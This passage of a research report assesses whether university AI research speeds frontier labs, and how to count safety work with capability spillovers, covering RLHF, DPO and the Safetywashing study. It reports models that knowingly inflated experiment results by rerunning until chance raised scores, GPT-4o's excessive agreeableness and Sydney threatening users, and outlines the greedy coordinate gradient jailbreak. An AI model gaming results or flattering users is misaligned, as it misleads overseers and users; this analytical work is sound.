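Once a method is public, other groups stop looking for it, so nobody can observe when one of them would have found it. The best evidence comes from groups that were already working on something similar.

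Companies developed methods similar to attention at about the same time. Bahdanau and colleagues posted their paper on 1 September 2014. About seven weeks later, a Facebook team posted memory networks, and a Google DeepMind team posted neural Turing machines, which read from a memory by taking a weighted average of its entries, as attention does. But neither system translated text, and Google's translation researchers had just published a design that still had the fixed-length bottleneck. Someone would still have had to apply weighted averaging to translation, so the head start there was probably at least several months.

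In 2012, three years before the Edinburgh paper on byte-pair encoding, Google researchers described a very similar way of building words from pieces for Japanese and Korean voice search. The Edinburgh paper probably gave Google no head start, but it may have given one to OpenAI, which used a version of byte-pair encoding in GPT-2.

FlashAttention falls somewhere in between. Five months before it appeared, two Google researchers, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats, showed how to compute attention without storing the whole table of scores. They focused on using less memory rather than on cutting memory traffic, which gave FlashAttention most of its speed. Nvidia engineers had published the running-total trick in 2018, and the FlashAttention team started from Nvidia's fast attention code for short texts. Companies already had so many of the pieces that 6 to 18 months seems a fair guess for FlashAttention's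 head start.

A funder could estimate an average from a larger set of cases. Suppose that once an idea is within reach, the chance that somebody else finds it is the same every month, and the average wait is *g* months. A rival paper that appears within three months of the first was probably under way already. If a fraction *d* of university inventions have a rival paper that close, then

*d* = 1 − e^(−3/*g*), which gives *g* = −3/ln(1 − *d*).

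If a third of inventions have a rival inventor, the average head start is 7.4 months. If only a tenth do, it is about 28 months. The rival can be a company or another university, as long as its chips don't come from the programme under review. Nobody seems to have counted the rivals for the methods in Barnett's catalogue. Such a count would overstate the head start wherever a company had already found a method and kept it secret, and would understate it if it were based on famous cases of simultaneous discovery.

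### From a head start to an earlier date

Developing a method 12 months earlier doesn't bring dangerous AI forward by 12 months. In the original tests, FlashAttention trained BERT 15% faster than Nvidia's record-holding code, so a lab that already had good software could get about 15% more training from the same chips.

The value of that in months depends on how fast the labs are moving anyway. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. The 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 works out at about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplied together, these give tenfold growth a year in effective compute, meaning the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently a lab uses it. At that rate, a 15% gain is worth

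12 × ln 1.15 / ln 10 = 0.73 months,

or about 22 days. If a dangerous capability depends on reaching some level of effective compute, and the labs reach that level during the 12-month head start, it arrives about 22 days early. If they reach it later, the next discoverer has caught up and most of the effect has gone.

Some of the gain lasts, because experiments that need less compute during those 12 months also speed up other research. In Tadepalli's model, 15% more compute makes software progress 6.5% faster, or 0.78 months of extra software research over the year. Software accounts for about 40% of the growth in effective compute here, so the lasting gain is about nine days of overall progress. This estimate is high because it assumes that every experiment needed 15% less compute and that new ideas don't get harder to find.

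The effect therefore depends heavily on when the dangerous capability arrives. An efficiency method published in 2022 has almost no effect on a capability that arrives in 2028, but one published in 2027 could bring it forward by the full amount.

### Papers, code and people

Labs can learn about university work by reading papers, running released code and hiring the people who wrote it. Muon, an optimiser that can replace AdamW for most of a model's parameters, reached labs in all three ways. Keller Jordan developed it with collaborators, including researchers at MIT, in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, Muon cut the training time by 21% in October 2024, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. The contest uses eight H100s, so a run at the new speed takes 3.3 GPU-hours. An entry-level British grant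 would cover about 3,000 such runs.

By February 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had adapted Muon for larger models. In July it released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a version of Muon. By then, OpenAI had hired Jordan. Muon went from its inventors' tests on one server to use in one of the strongest open models within nine months.

When companies hire academics, they gain knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. The 2024 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index reports that 41% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2011, and 71% in 2022. Learning to run large training jobs on a public machine is likely to make a student more useful to a frontier lab.

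If a lab hires a researcher who trained on the programme's compute but would otherwise have hired someone almost as good, the programme has contributed only the difference in skill between them, which may be small at companies with many strong applicants. Better access to chips might also persuade some researchers to stay at universities, which would slow the labs slightly. Nobody has measured whether this effect is larger or smaller than the effect of the extra training. Safety teams hire from the same universities, so at least some of the added skill goes to safety.

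### Why the largest fleets gain the most

When a university publishes a more efficient method, everyone can use it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, where more people can reach a given level of performance because it costs less, from a performance effect, where a given budget buys better performance.

In their model, a developer invests *i* dollars. Hardware prices turn the dollars into a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms turn the operations into performance:

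*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Better algorithms raise *f*ₐ, which increases *p* for the same *i* and reduces the *i* needed for a given *p*. The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because both algorithms and hardware improved.

Because of the performance effect, university research can matter for the most dangerous systems even though universities don't build them. A method that halves the compute needed for training is like doubling everyone's chips. A group with four GPUs gains the equivalent of four more, while OpenAI, at its size in December 2025, gains the equivalent of another 1.7 million. The small group can then do something that others did years ago, but OpenAI can do something nobody has done before. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first among the largest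 investors in compute. Some methods, such as the Transformer, also save a larger fraction of compute at larger scales, which widens the lead further.

One exception is a task with a performance ceiling, where the leader can't improve much and the others catch up. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra efficiency there mostly reduces the compute needed for the same result. The labs probably won't soon reach a ceiling on the capabilities that worry people most, such as finding security flaws or evading human control.

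The access effect adds a separate danger because it shortens the time the rest of the world has to prepare between a leading lab gaining a dangerous capability and less careful developers getting it too. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, a method that halves compute needs lets it reach the capability 3.6 months sooner. A smaller developer with a fixed budget progresses more slowly. Its hardware improves about 1.4-fold a year, based on the two-year doubling time that Pilz and colleagues cite, and its algorithms improve 2.5-fold, for a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. The same method lets that developer reach the capability 6.6 months sooner, so the time to prepare shrinks by three months.

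This calculation assumes that nobody else would have published the method before either date. Smaller developers can't use a method that the labs keep secret until someone else publishes it. A university paper can therefore bring the method to everyone else years early, even if it has no effect on a leading lab that already uses it.

### The case that universities now matter little

Secrecy makes such duplication more likely, because universities can't read the labs' internal reports, although labs can read university papers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."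 A company that thinks its methods are worth hiding from other labs has probably found at least some things that universities haven't.

Labs can also test far more ideas than academics can. The chips OpenAI used for research and training in 2025 would take about 50 seconds to supply the 11,800 GPU-hours behind a typical foundation model paper.

The newest reason is that the labs now use AI to do much of their research. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did from March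 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate depends a good deal on the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and 1.4 if models from other labs are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up over the next year.

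Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. (Cotra works at METR but wasn't on the project.) Progress comes partly from larger training runs, which haven't been growing any faster, so algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Improving algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must be getting through 4 to 9 times as much work. The easier ideas also run out sooner at this pace, so Cotra thinks the figure today may be about 10. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

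Other measures support this. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In an internal Anthropic test of how much each new model can speed up training code, the speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day, but acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

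Academics can use AI too, but not the same AI as companies. In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that companies have stronger unreleased models, and guesses that they run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a training script using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a small pilot on a single engineering task, but it suggests that a lab that gets each new model months early has a real advantage.

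University work speeds up AI progress less when company labs move faster, for two reasons. If labs did research twice as fast, someone else might make the same discovery after 6 months instead of 12. A 15% efficiency gain would also be worth 11 days of progress instead of 22, because the labs would need only half the time to make the same progress without it.

However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. If dangerous capabilities are only a year or two away, methods that universities publish now would still have their head start when those capabilities arrive. On that timeline, much of the hardware that Britain plans to install by 2030 would come too late to make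 them arrive sooner.

### What AI still fails to invent

Labs may still need other people's ideas even if their engineering gets faster. Epoch AI tested this by asking models to match a recent human invention they had never seen. Self-distillation policy optimisation, or SDPO, is a way for a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. A university-led group centred on ETH Zurich developed it and published it in January 2026.

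In an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The models had to come up with a new training technique, implement it, run the experiments and improve on a strong baseline. On a generous reading, Sol got 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

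Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and their transcripts show that they did this knowingly. A lab that relied on this kind of work would have to check all of it.

Two newer models fell short of the SDPO paper's results, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

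Two other tests showed a similar weakness. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports case studies in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors judged the results. The agents handled the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of research. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

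These results conflict less with METR's findings at Anthropic than they might seem to, because Epoch AI left the models to work alone on one hard problem, whereas Anthropic's researchers choose the problems, direct many agents and discard the failures. AI can double the speed of that process without being able to replace the people in it. Epoch AI also tested only one invention, and both of the models without prior knowledge of SDPO now have stronger successors.

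This suggests that small, testable improvements from universities are losing their value fastest. A lab's agents can try hundreds of variations on an optimiser or a piece of GPU code, so another group's variation would give the lab only a short head start. A new kind of training method is harder for agents to find, and labs with plenty of AI labour could test and adopt it sooner than before. The average university paper therefore matters less, though a rare, original one may matter more.

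### When outside work could matter more

More compute would let academics run their own research agents. The test that Epoch AI gave each model would use less than a third of an entry-level British grant. In January 2026, a Stanford-led team used an open model to write GPU code for part of AlphaFold, the protein-structure system. The team's method, TTT-Discover, keeps training a model while it works on a single problem. The team's code was over 15% faster than the best human versions, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*.

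If agents make each academic several times as productive, past output per GPU-hour will underestimate what the next grant produces. But agents need a lot of compute, and the labs have far more agents and compute than academics do, so academic output could grow substantially while its share of the total falls. The value of *a* depends on whether academics use their agents to pursue ideas the labs wouldn't try or to repeat searches the labs have already finished in private.

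A slowdown at the labs would increase the academic share more reliably. In Gan's model, the common rule on capability research makes progress 3.8 times slower, so an efficiency gain worth 22 days at full speed would be worth about 85 days. If universities did 5% of the research that feeds into frontier models and only the labs slowed down, the university share would rise to about 17%. Labs would also take longer to make the same discoveries themselves, so each head start would last longer.

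The effect depends on what the rule restricts. A limit on the size of training runs would let labs keep collecting better methods, including those from universities, and apply them all at once when the limit ended. A rule that delayed the use of new models in research would reduce the labs' advantage over academics, who have to wait for the public release anyway. A cap on total capability research would slow frontier progress most, but it might not cover universities, and a large public computer could then become one of the easier ways around it.

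It is uncertain whether any of this will happen. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic indicated that it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A funder who expects such an agreement should give university capability research more weight in *a* than one who expects the race to continue.

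## How to count safety research that also improves capabilities

So far, this report has counted each project as either safety or capability research, but some are both. A spillover is the effect that research done for one purpose has on the other. For example, a faster way to train models may let a safety team run more experiments. Alignment training and interpretability, two subfields where people dispute the size of the spillover, make up 48% of the safety papers in the July conference count. Counting both as capability research instead would nearly halve the safety share.

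The simplest rule is to classify a project by its author's aim. A funder can apply this rule before the project has results, and a count based on titles and abstracts approximates it, because abstracts usually describe aims. But people can use a method in ways its author didn't intend, and applicants can describe their aims to suit the funder. Another rule is to measure the project's effects on both safety and capabilities. The most demanding rule is to count only the effects that general progress wouldn't have produced anyway.

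Suppose that among ordinary models, each extra point on a capability test comes with two extra points on a safety test. One new method adds 3 points of capability and 10 of safety, and another adds 6 of capability and 10 of safety. Both count as safety research, whether judged by their aim or by their measured effect on safety. But general progress that raised capability by 3 points would have raised safety by 6, so the first method is 4 points ahead of the trend. The second method's capability gain would have come with 12 points of safety, so that method is 2 points behind.

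### Learning from human feedback

The best-known real case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It began with *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a joint project of safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the clip they preferred from each pair. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the robot or game player then trained to earn a high predicted reward. About 5,000 comparisons took five hours of human work, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage.

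OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that was good at continuing text but often didn't follow users' instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model on new prompts to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way.

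InstructGPT was safety research in its aims. Ouyang and colleagues wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and saw their method as a building block for aligning AI systems more capable than people.

Judged by its measured effects, InstructGPT advanced both safety and capabilities. It gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. When summarising or answering questions about a given text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but was no less biased. It was also far more useful. Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, which is about a fifth of what an entry-level British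 grant could provide if the hardware ran at full speed.

The size of the capability gain depends on what one counts as a capability. InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, although mixing some of the original training text back in recovered most of the loss. Someone who measured capabilities only with those tests would conclude that RLHF improved safety but slightly reduced capabilities, whereas measuring them by what customers wanted would show a bigger gain than making the model 100 times larger.

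Some effects on safety were bad. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions too, and when told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than a GPT-3 of the same size. Training on human approval can also teach a model to flatter. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable. This happened partly because the company had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

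### Christiano's defence

Applying the third rule to RLHF requires guessing what would have happened without it. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defends that decision in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thinks it is hard to work productively on harder alignment problems before someone has implemented the basic solutions. He was interested in methods for supervising AI whose work people can't judge unaided, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Like RLHF, these methods need a model that can learn from expensive human judgments, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to considered that impractical.

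He also thinks the harm was small. He argues that other companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and that having models imitate good examples worked nearly as well at the time. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. In his view, if safety researchers had held RLHF back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt when they caught up. But he doesn't think all work on RLHF helps safety, and says each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure.

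A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to about $10 billion of new investment in AI capabilities. Christiano attributed the excitement mostly to ChatGPT being free and easy to use, the underlying model having improved a lot since GPT-3, and the public not having noticed how good language models already were.

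The two sides disagreed less once they used the same numbers. The commenter put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed the increase would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The commenter thought much of the new money would go directly towards human-level AI, and so would do three to five times as much harm as typical AI investment. Multiplying the one or two weeks by that factor gives roughly 3 to 10 weeks.

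They also disagreed about whether anything other than RLHF would have worked as well. Soon after ChatGPT, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney and sometimes threatened or insulted users. The commenter took this as evidence that a chatbot trained without RLHF wasn't commercially viable, but relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. It would be good evidence if that guess were confirmed.

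Another commenter pointed out that if others would have invented RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have arrived too. Christiano replied that doing things sooner still matters. That is right, but it applies equally to the commercial effects, so the third rule reduces both *a* and *b*. The rule favours RLHF only if the later safety work was less likely than the commercial work to happen without RLHF. That seems plausible, because companies had an obvious reason to make chatbots useful and much less reason to study debate between AI systems.

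On the timing measure, RLHF did good if it brought important safeguards forward by more than the one to ten weeks in these estimates. It may well have, because labs now use some form of learning from feedback to train models to refuse dangerous requests. But nobody has estimated *b* even as roughly as Christiano and the commenter estimated *a*. Counting the whole effort as safety because of its aim would hide the question of whether *b* is larger than *a*.

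### Direct preference optimisation

Universities joined this line of research with a method that needs less compute. RLHF requires a separate reward model, and the language model has to keep generating new answers during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method from Stanford that requires neither.

RLHF tries to give answers a high reward without moving too far from the model it started with. Let *r*(*y*) be the reward for answer *y* to some prompt, *p*₀(*y*) the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and *β* the strength of the pull back towards the starting model. The best possible model then gives the answer with probability

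*p*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*.

*Z* makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. It is hopeless to calculate, because there are far too many possible answers. But the equation also works in the other direction, and gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

*r*(*y*) = *β* log(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) + *β* log *Z*.

RLHF normally assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

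chance = 1/(1 + exp(*r*(*y*₂) − *r*(*y*₁))).

Both answers are to the same prompt, so they have the same *Z*, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The difference contains only probabilities that the two models can calculate directly. DPO adjusts the language model until the chances given by its formula match the choices people made. For example, suppose *β* is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The formula then gives a four-in-five chance that a person would choose the preferred answer, so the model needs only a small further change. It would need a larger change if it had ranked the two answers the wrong way round.

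Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. They found that it controlled the sentiment of text better than standard RLHF, and did as well or better at summarising and answering single questions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says DPO is appealing because it is much simpler to implement and more stable in training.

Companies adopted DPO quickly. The French company Mistral used it for the chat version of its Mixtral model in December 2023, about seven months after the Stanford paper. Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024, after finding that it took less compute than the usual reinforcement learning method and worked better for following instructions. Alibaba used it for Qwen2 the same year, and OpenAI began offering it to customers for adapting its models. Barnett's catalogue covers only pre-training, so it omits at least one university method,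 DPO, that reached leading models.

The three rules disagree about DPO as well. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to make AI systems safer and easier to control as well as better performing, so a reader sorting papers by aim would probably classify theirs as alignment training. The measured effect is mainly a lower cost. DPO optimizes the same objective as RLHF and works with whatever preferences a developer supplies, whether for careful refusals or for obedience, so it makes shaping a model's behaviour cheaper for everyone who wants to do it.

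The effect was probably small in both directions relative to general progress. In April 2023, a team at Alibaba and Tsinghua published a way to learn from ranked answers without reinforcement learning, and Google researchers published another about two weeks before DPO. DPO therefore had at least two rival inventors by the earlier test, which was a similar paper within three months. Neither rival method was as widely adopted as DPO, so the Stanford team may still have saved other developers some months of trial and error.

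### Capabilities externalities

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for safety researchers written before ChatGPT, calls it a "capabilities externality" when work meant to improve a safety measure also makes a model more capable in general. The term comes from economics, where pollution is an externality because the factory doesn't pay for it.

They gave learning from user preferences as an example. People prefer clever assistants, so a model trained on preferences about summaries, code and answers to questions will tend to become cleverer. They said the same about truthfulness, which they divided into accuracy, calibration (being as confident as one's accuracy justifies) and honesty. Making a model more accurate is ordinary capability research, so a researcher who wants a clear gain in safety should work on calibration or honesty.

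Hendrycks and Mazeika asked safety researchers to report both the improvement on a safety measure and the change on a measure that tracks general ability. They count a project as safety progress if it improves the balance between the two, and they advise cautious researchers to look for methods that leave general ability roughly unchanged. Their example was anomaly detection, or noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it without making the classifier more accurate.

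They responded to the objection that some safety research needs more capable models by saying that many important problems can be studied without them, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build those models.

However, the two-number test would have missed most of what people argue about in RLHF. InstructGPT's scores on standard benchmarks fell slightly, so it would have passed easily, and the test doesn't measure the investment that followed ChatGPT. The test works better for methods whose main effects show up in the model than for methods that turn a research project into a product.

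### What the *Safetywashing* study measured

Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika took part in a larger test of the idea. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether models score higher on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. (This Ren is not the first author of *ZeRO-Offload*.) Safetywashing means presenting capability gains as safety gains, by analogy with greenwashing.

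A model's capability score is a weighted sum of its scores on 12 benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The weights are the ones that make the sum vary most across 26 chat models, after each benchmark is rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. It captured 71% of all the variation in the benchmark scores, so one number described most of the difference between a strong model and a weak one. The capability score was 4.58 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters.

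They then ranked the models by capability score and by score on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer behaviour, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

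| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising strong models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, meant for research on supervising strong models | 77.7% |
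| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study largely tracked models' general ability, so a lab could raise them by training a bigger model. On some others, more capable models did worse, so general progress would make those problems harder.

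Small changes in how researchers measure a property can decide which group it belongs to. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration term and a term that shrinks as the model gets more accurate. Across different models, differences in accuracy outweigh differences in calibration. The score is still reasonable for comparing two calibration methods on the same model.

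The smaller correlations in the table are imprecise. With 26 independent models, a correlation of −31% would have a 95% confidence interval from about −63% to 8%. Many of the models were closely related, so the true uncertainty is larger. The correlations around 80% are much more precise, with intervals from roughly 60% to 91%.

These results also don't show that research using a high-correlation benchmark is capability research, because they compare different models, while a safety project usually changes one model and measures the difference. A real safety property can also improve as models get smarter. Under the third rule, such a property would need less dedicated research, but it could still be important. A high correlation is therefore a reason for funders to ask applicants for results at a fixed level of capability. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last once a benchmark becomes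 popular, and prefer tests designed to separate safety from capability.

Several of the same researchers later built MASK, a benchmark released in 2025 that, unlike TruthfulQA, measures honesty separately from knowledge. Researchers first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. A model that is simply wrong doesn't count as lying, because the test compares its statements with its own beliefs and not with the facts. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

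### Benchmarks as targets

Developers also try to score well on benchmarks meant for safety research, such as GPQA, from New York University. Its creators wanted to help researchers study how people might supervise an AI that knows more than they do, so they sought questions whose answers non-experts couldn't check even with the internet. In 2023, the best system they tested, based on GPT-4, got 39% right. Labs soon began quoting GPQA scores when they launched new models, and by late 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on the subset that labs usually report.

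GPQA was intended as safety research, but at least part of its measured effect was to give labs a target for scientific reasoning. That effect was probably modest relative to general progress, because labs already had plenty of hard science and mathematics tests to train towards.

Benchmarks where more capable models score worse are safer to fund because they don't reward general capability research. A developer who wants a better score on WMDP has to remove dangerous knowledge from the model or block access to it, since further ordinary training makes the score worse. Someone with bad intentions could still use the benchmark to check what a model knows about weapons.

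### The dispute over interpretability

Ren and colleagues left out interpretability, the study of how models work internally, because it had no well-established benchmarks. Their correlations therefore can't show whether it mostly helps safety. The reason to think it does is that researchers have used it to look for hidden knowledge and deception, while hardly any of the large gains in AI capabilities came from it.

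The best example of safety research improving capabilities came partly from universities. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a Transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever followed it. Later that year a Stanford-led group turned this copying task into a small test for designs that might replace attention. The existing alternatives did badly, so the group built a new one, H3, that could pass. Albert Gu at Carnegie Mellon and Tri Dao at Princeton used a similar test for their Mamba design in 2023. Alibaba's open models use gated delta networks, which improve on Mamba's successor.

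How much credit interpretability deserves is debatable. Researchers had used tests of recall for years, including in the 2014 work on neural Turing machines, so the Stanford group might have found the same weakness without induction heads. Even so, the case shows how a spillover could grow, because as researchers get better at explaining a model's failures, they also get better at fixing them.

For now, most interpretability work seems best counted as safety research, with a small allowance for capability gains. The allowance should be smaller for a project that studies how a model conceals information than for one that looks for inefficiencies in how it learns.

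### Capability research that helps safety

Capability research can also improve safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that pre-training makes models more accurate, more robust and easier to monitor, and that an agent that understands the world better may cause fewer accidents.

Safety experiments also use models and tools that came from capability research. The *Safetywashing* tests ran largely on open models, which their developers had released for general use. One of the attacks in the study, greedy coordinate gradient, finds a string of characters that makes a model comply with harmful requests. It calculates how each change to the string would affect the model's answer, so it needs access to the model's internals. Its inventors at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere developed it on open models and found that the same strings often worked on closed chatbots. Safety researchers also use vLLM to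 run models and DPO to train them.

The third rule reduces this credit too, because companies released most of the open models. Academic capability research deserves credit mainly for software and methods that no company was about to publish. Even then, a tool that saves everyone 20% of their compute mostly helps capability research, which uses most of the compute.

### Spillovers in the proportional test

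The proportional test in its basic form assumed that neither kind of research helps the other. To drop that assumption, suppose that each unit of safety research also does as much for capabilities as *u* units of capability research, and that each unit of capability research does as much for safety as *v* units of safety research. A grant of one unit with a safety share of *m* then adds *m* + *v*(1 − *m*) to safety and (1 − *m*) + *um* to capabilities. The existing totals become *S* + *vC* and *C* + *uS*. Safety grows faster when

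(*m* + *v*(1 − *m*))/(*S* + *vC*) > ((1 − *m*) + *um*)/(*C* + *uS*).

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

(1 − *uv*) × *mC* > (1 − *uv*) × (1 − *m*)*S*.

As long as *uv* is less than 1, this is the same as the original condition, so the threshold is still safety's current share of research. Spillovers narrow the gap between the growth rates of safety and capabilities, but they don't change which is higher.

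The threshold does move if the grant's projects have unusual spillovers. In the earlier example of 5 units of safety research and 95 of capability research, suppose *u* is 0.2 and *v* is 0 in the world as a whole. If the grant's safety projects each have a *u* of 1, so that they help capabilities as much as ordinary capability research does, the threshold rises from 5% to 5.2%. With a *u* of 10, it rises to 9.8%. Moderate spillovers therefore have little effect on the threshold for a general programme, because most of its effect on capabilities comes from its capability projects, though rare cases like RLHF could matter a lot.

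Capability spillovers matter more to a funder who supports only safety research. A safety project does net good when its spillover, *u*, is less than *w*, the amount of capability research that one unit of safety research makes up for. MATS's estimate of 5 to 10 for *w* leaves room for a large spillover. InstructGPT's spillover might have exceeded even that if capabilities are measured by usefulness, because it took so little compute to beat a model over 100 times its size.

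### Gan's result on committing in advance

Funders usually have to decide how much compute to reserve for safety before they know how large the spillovers will be. Gan studies this problem for a regulator who sets the split of compute inside one frontier lab. For the same 18-month scenario as before, Gan assumes the lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. This split doesn't describe universities, which serve no customers and spend much of their compute on applied science.

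The regulator doesn't know which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. In some, safety research is less productive than expected, or its findings stop working on stronger models. In three, safety work also advances capabilities, with each unit of safety compute counting as 0.2 units of capability research, the same as a *u* of 0.2. For each description, Gan calculates the lowest catastrophe risk the regulator could achieve if it knew in advance that the description was true. The regulator then picks the fixed split that comes closest to those figures in the worst case.

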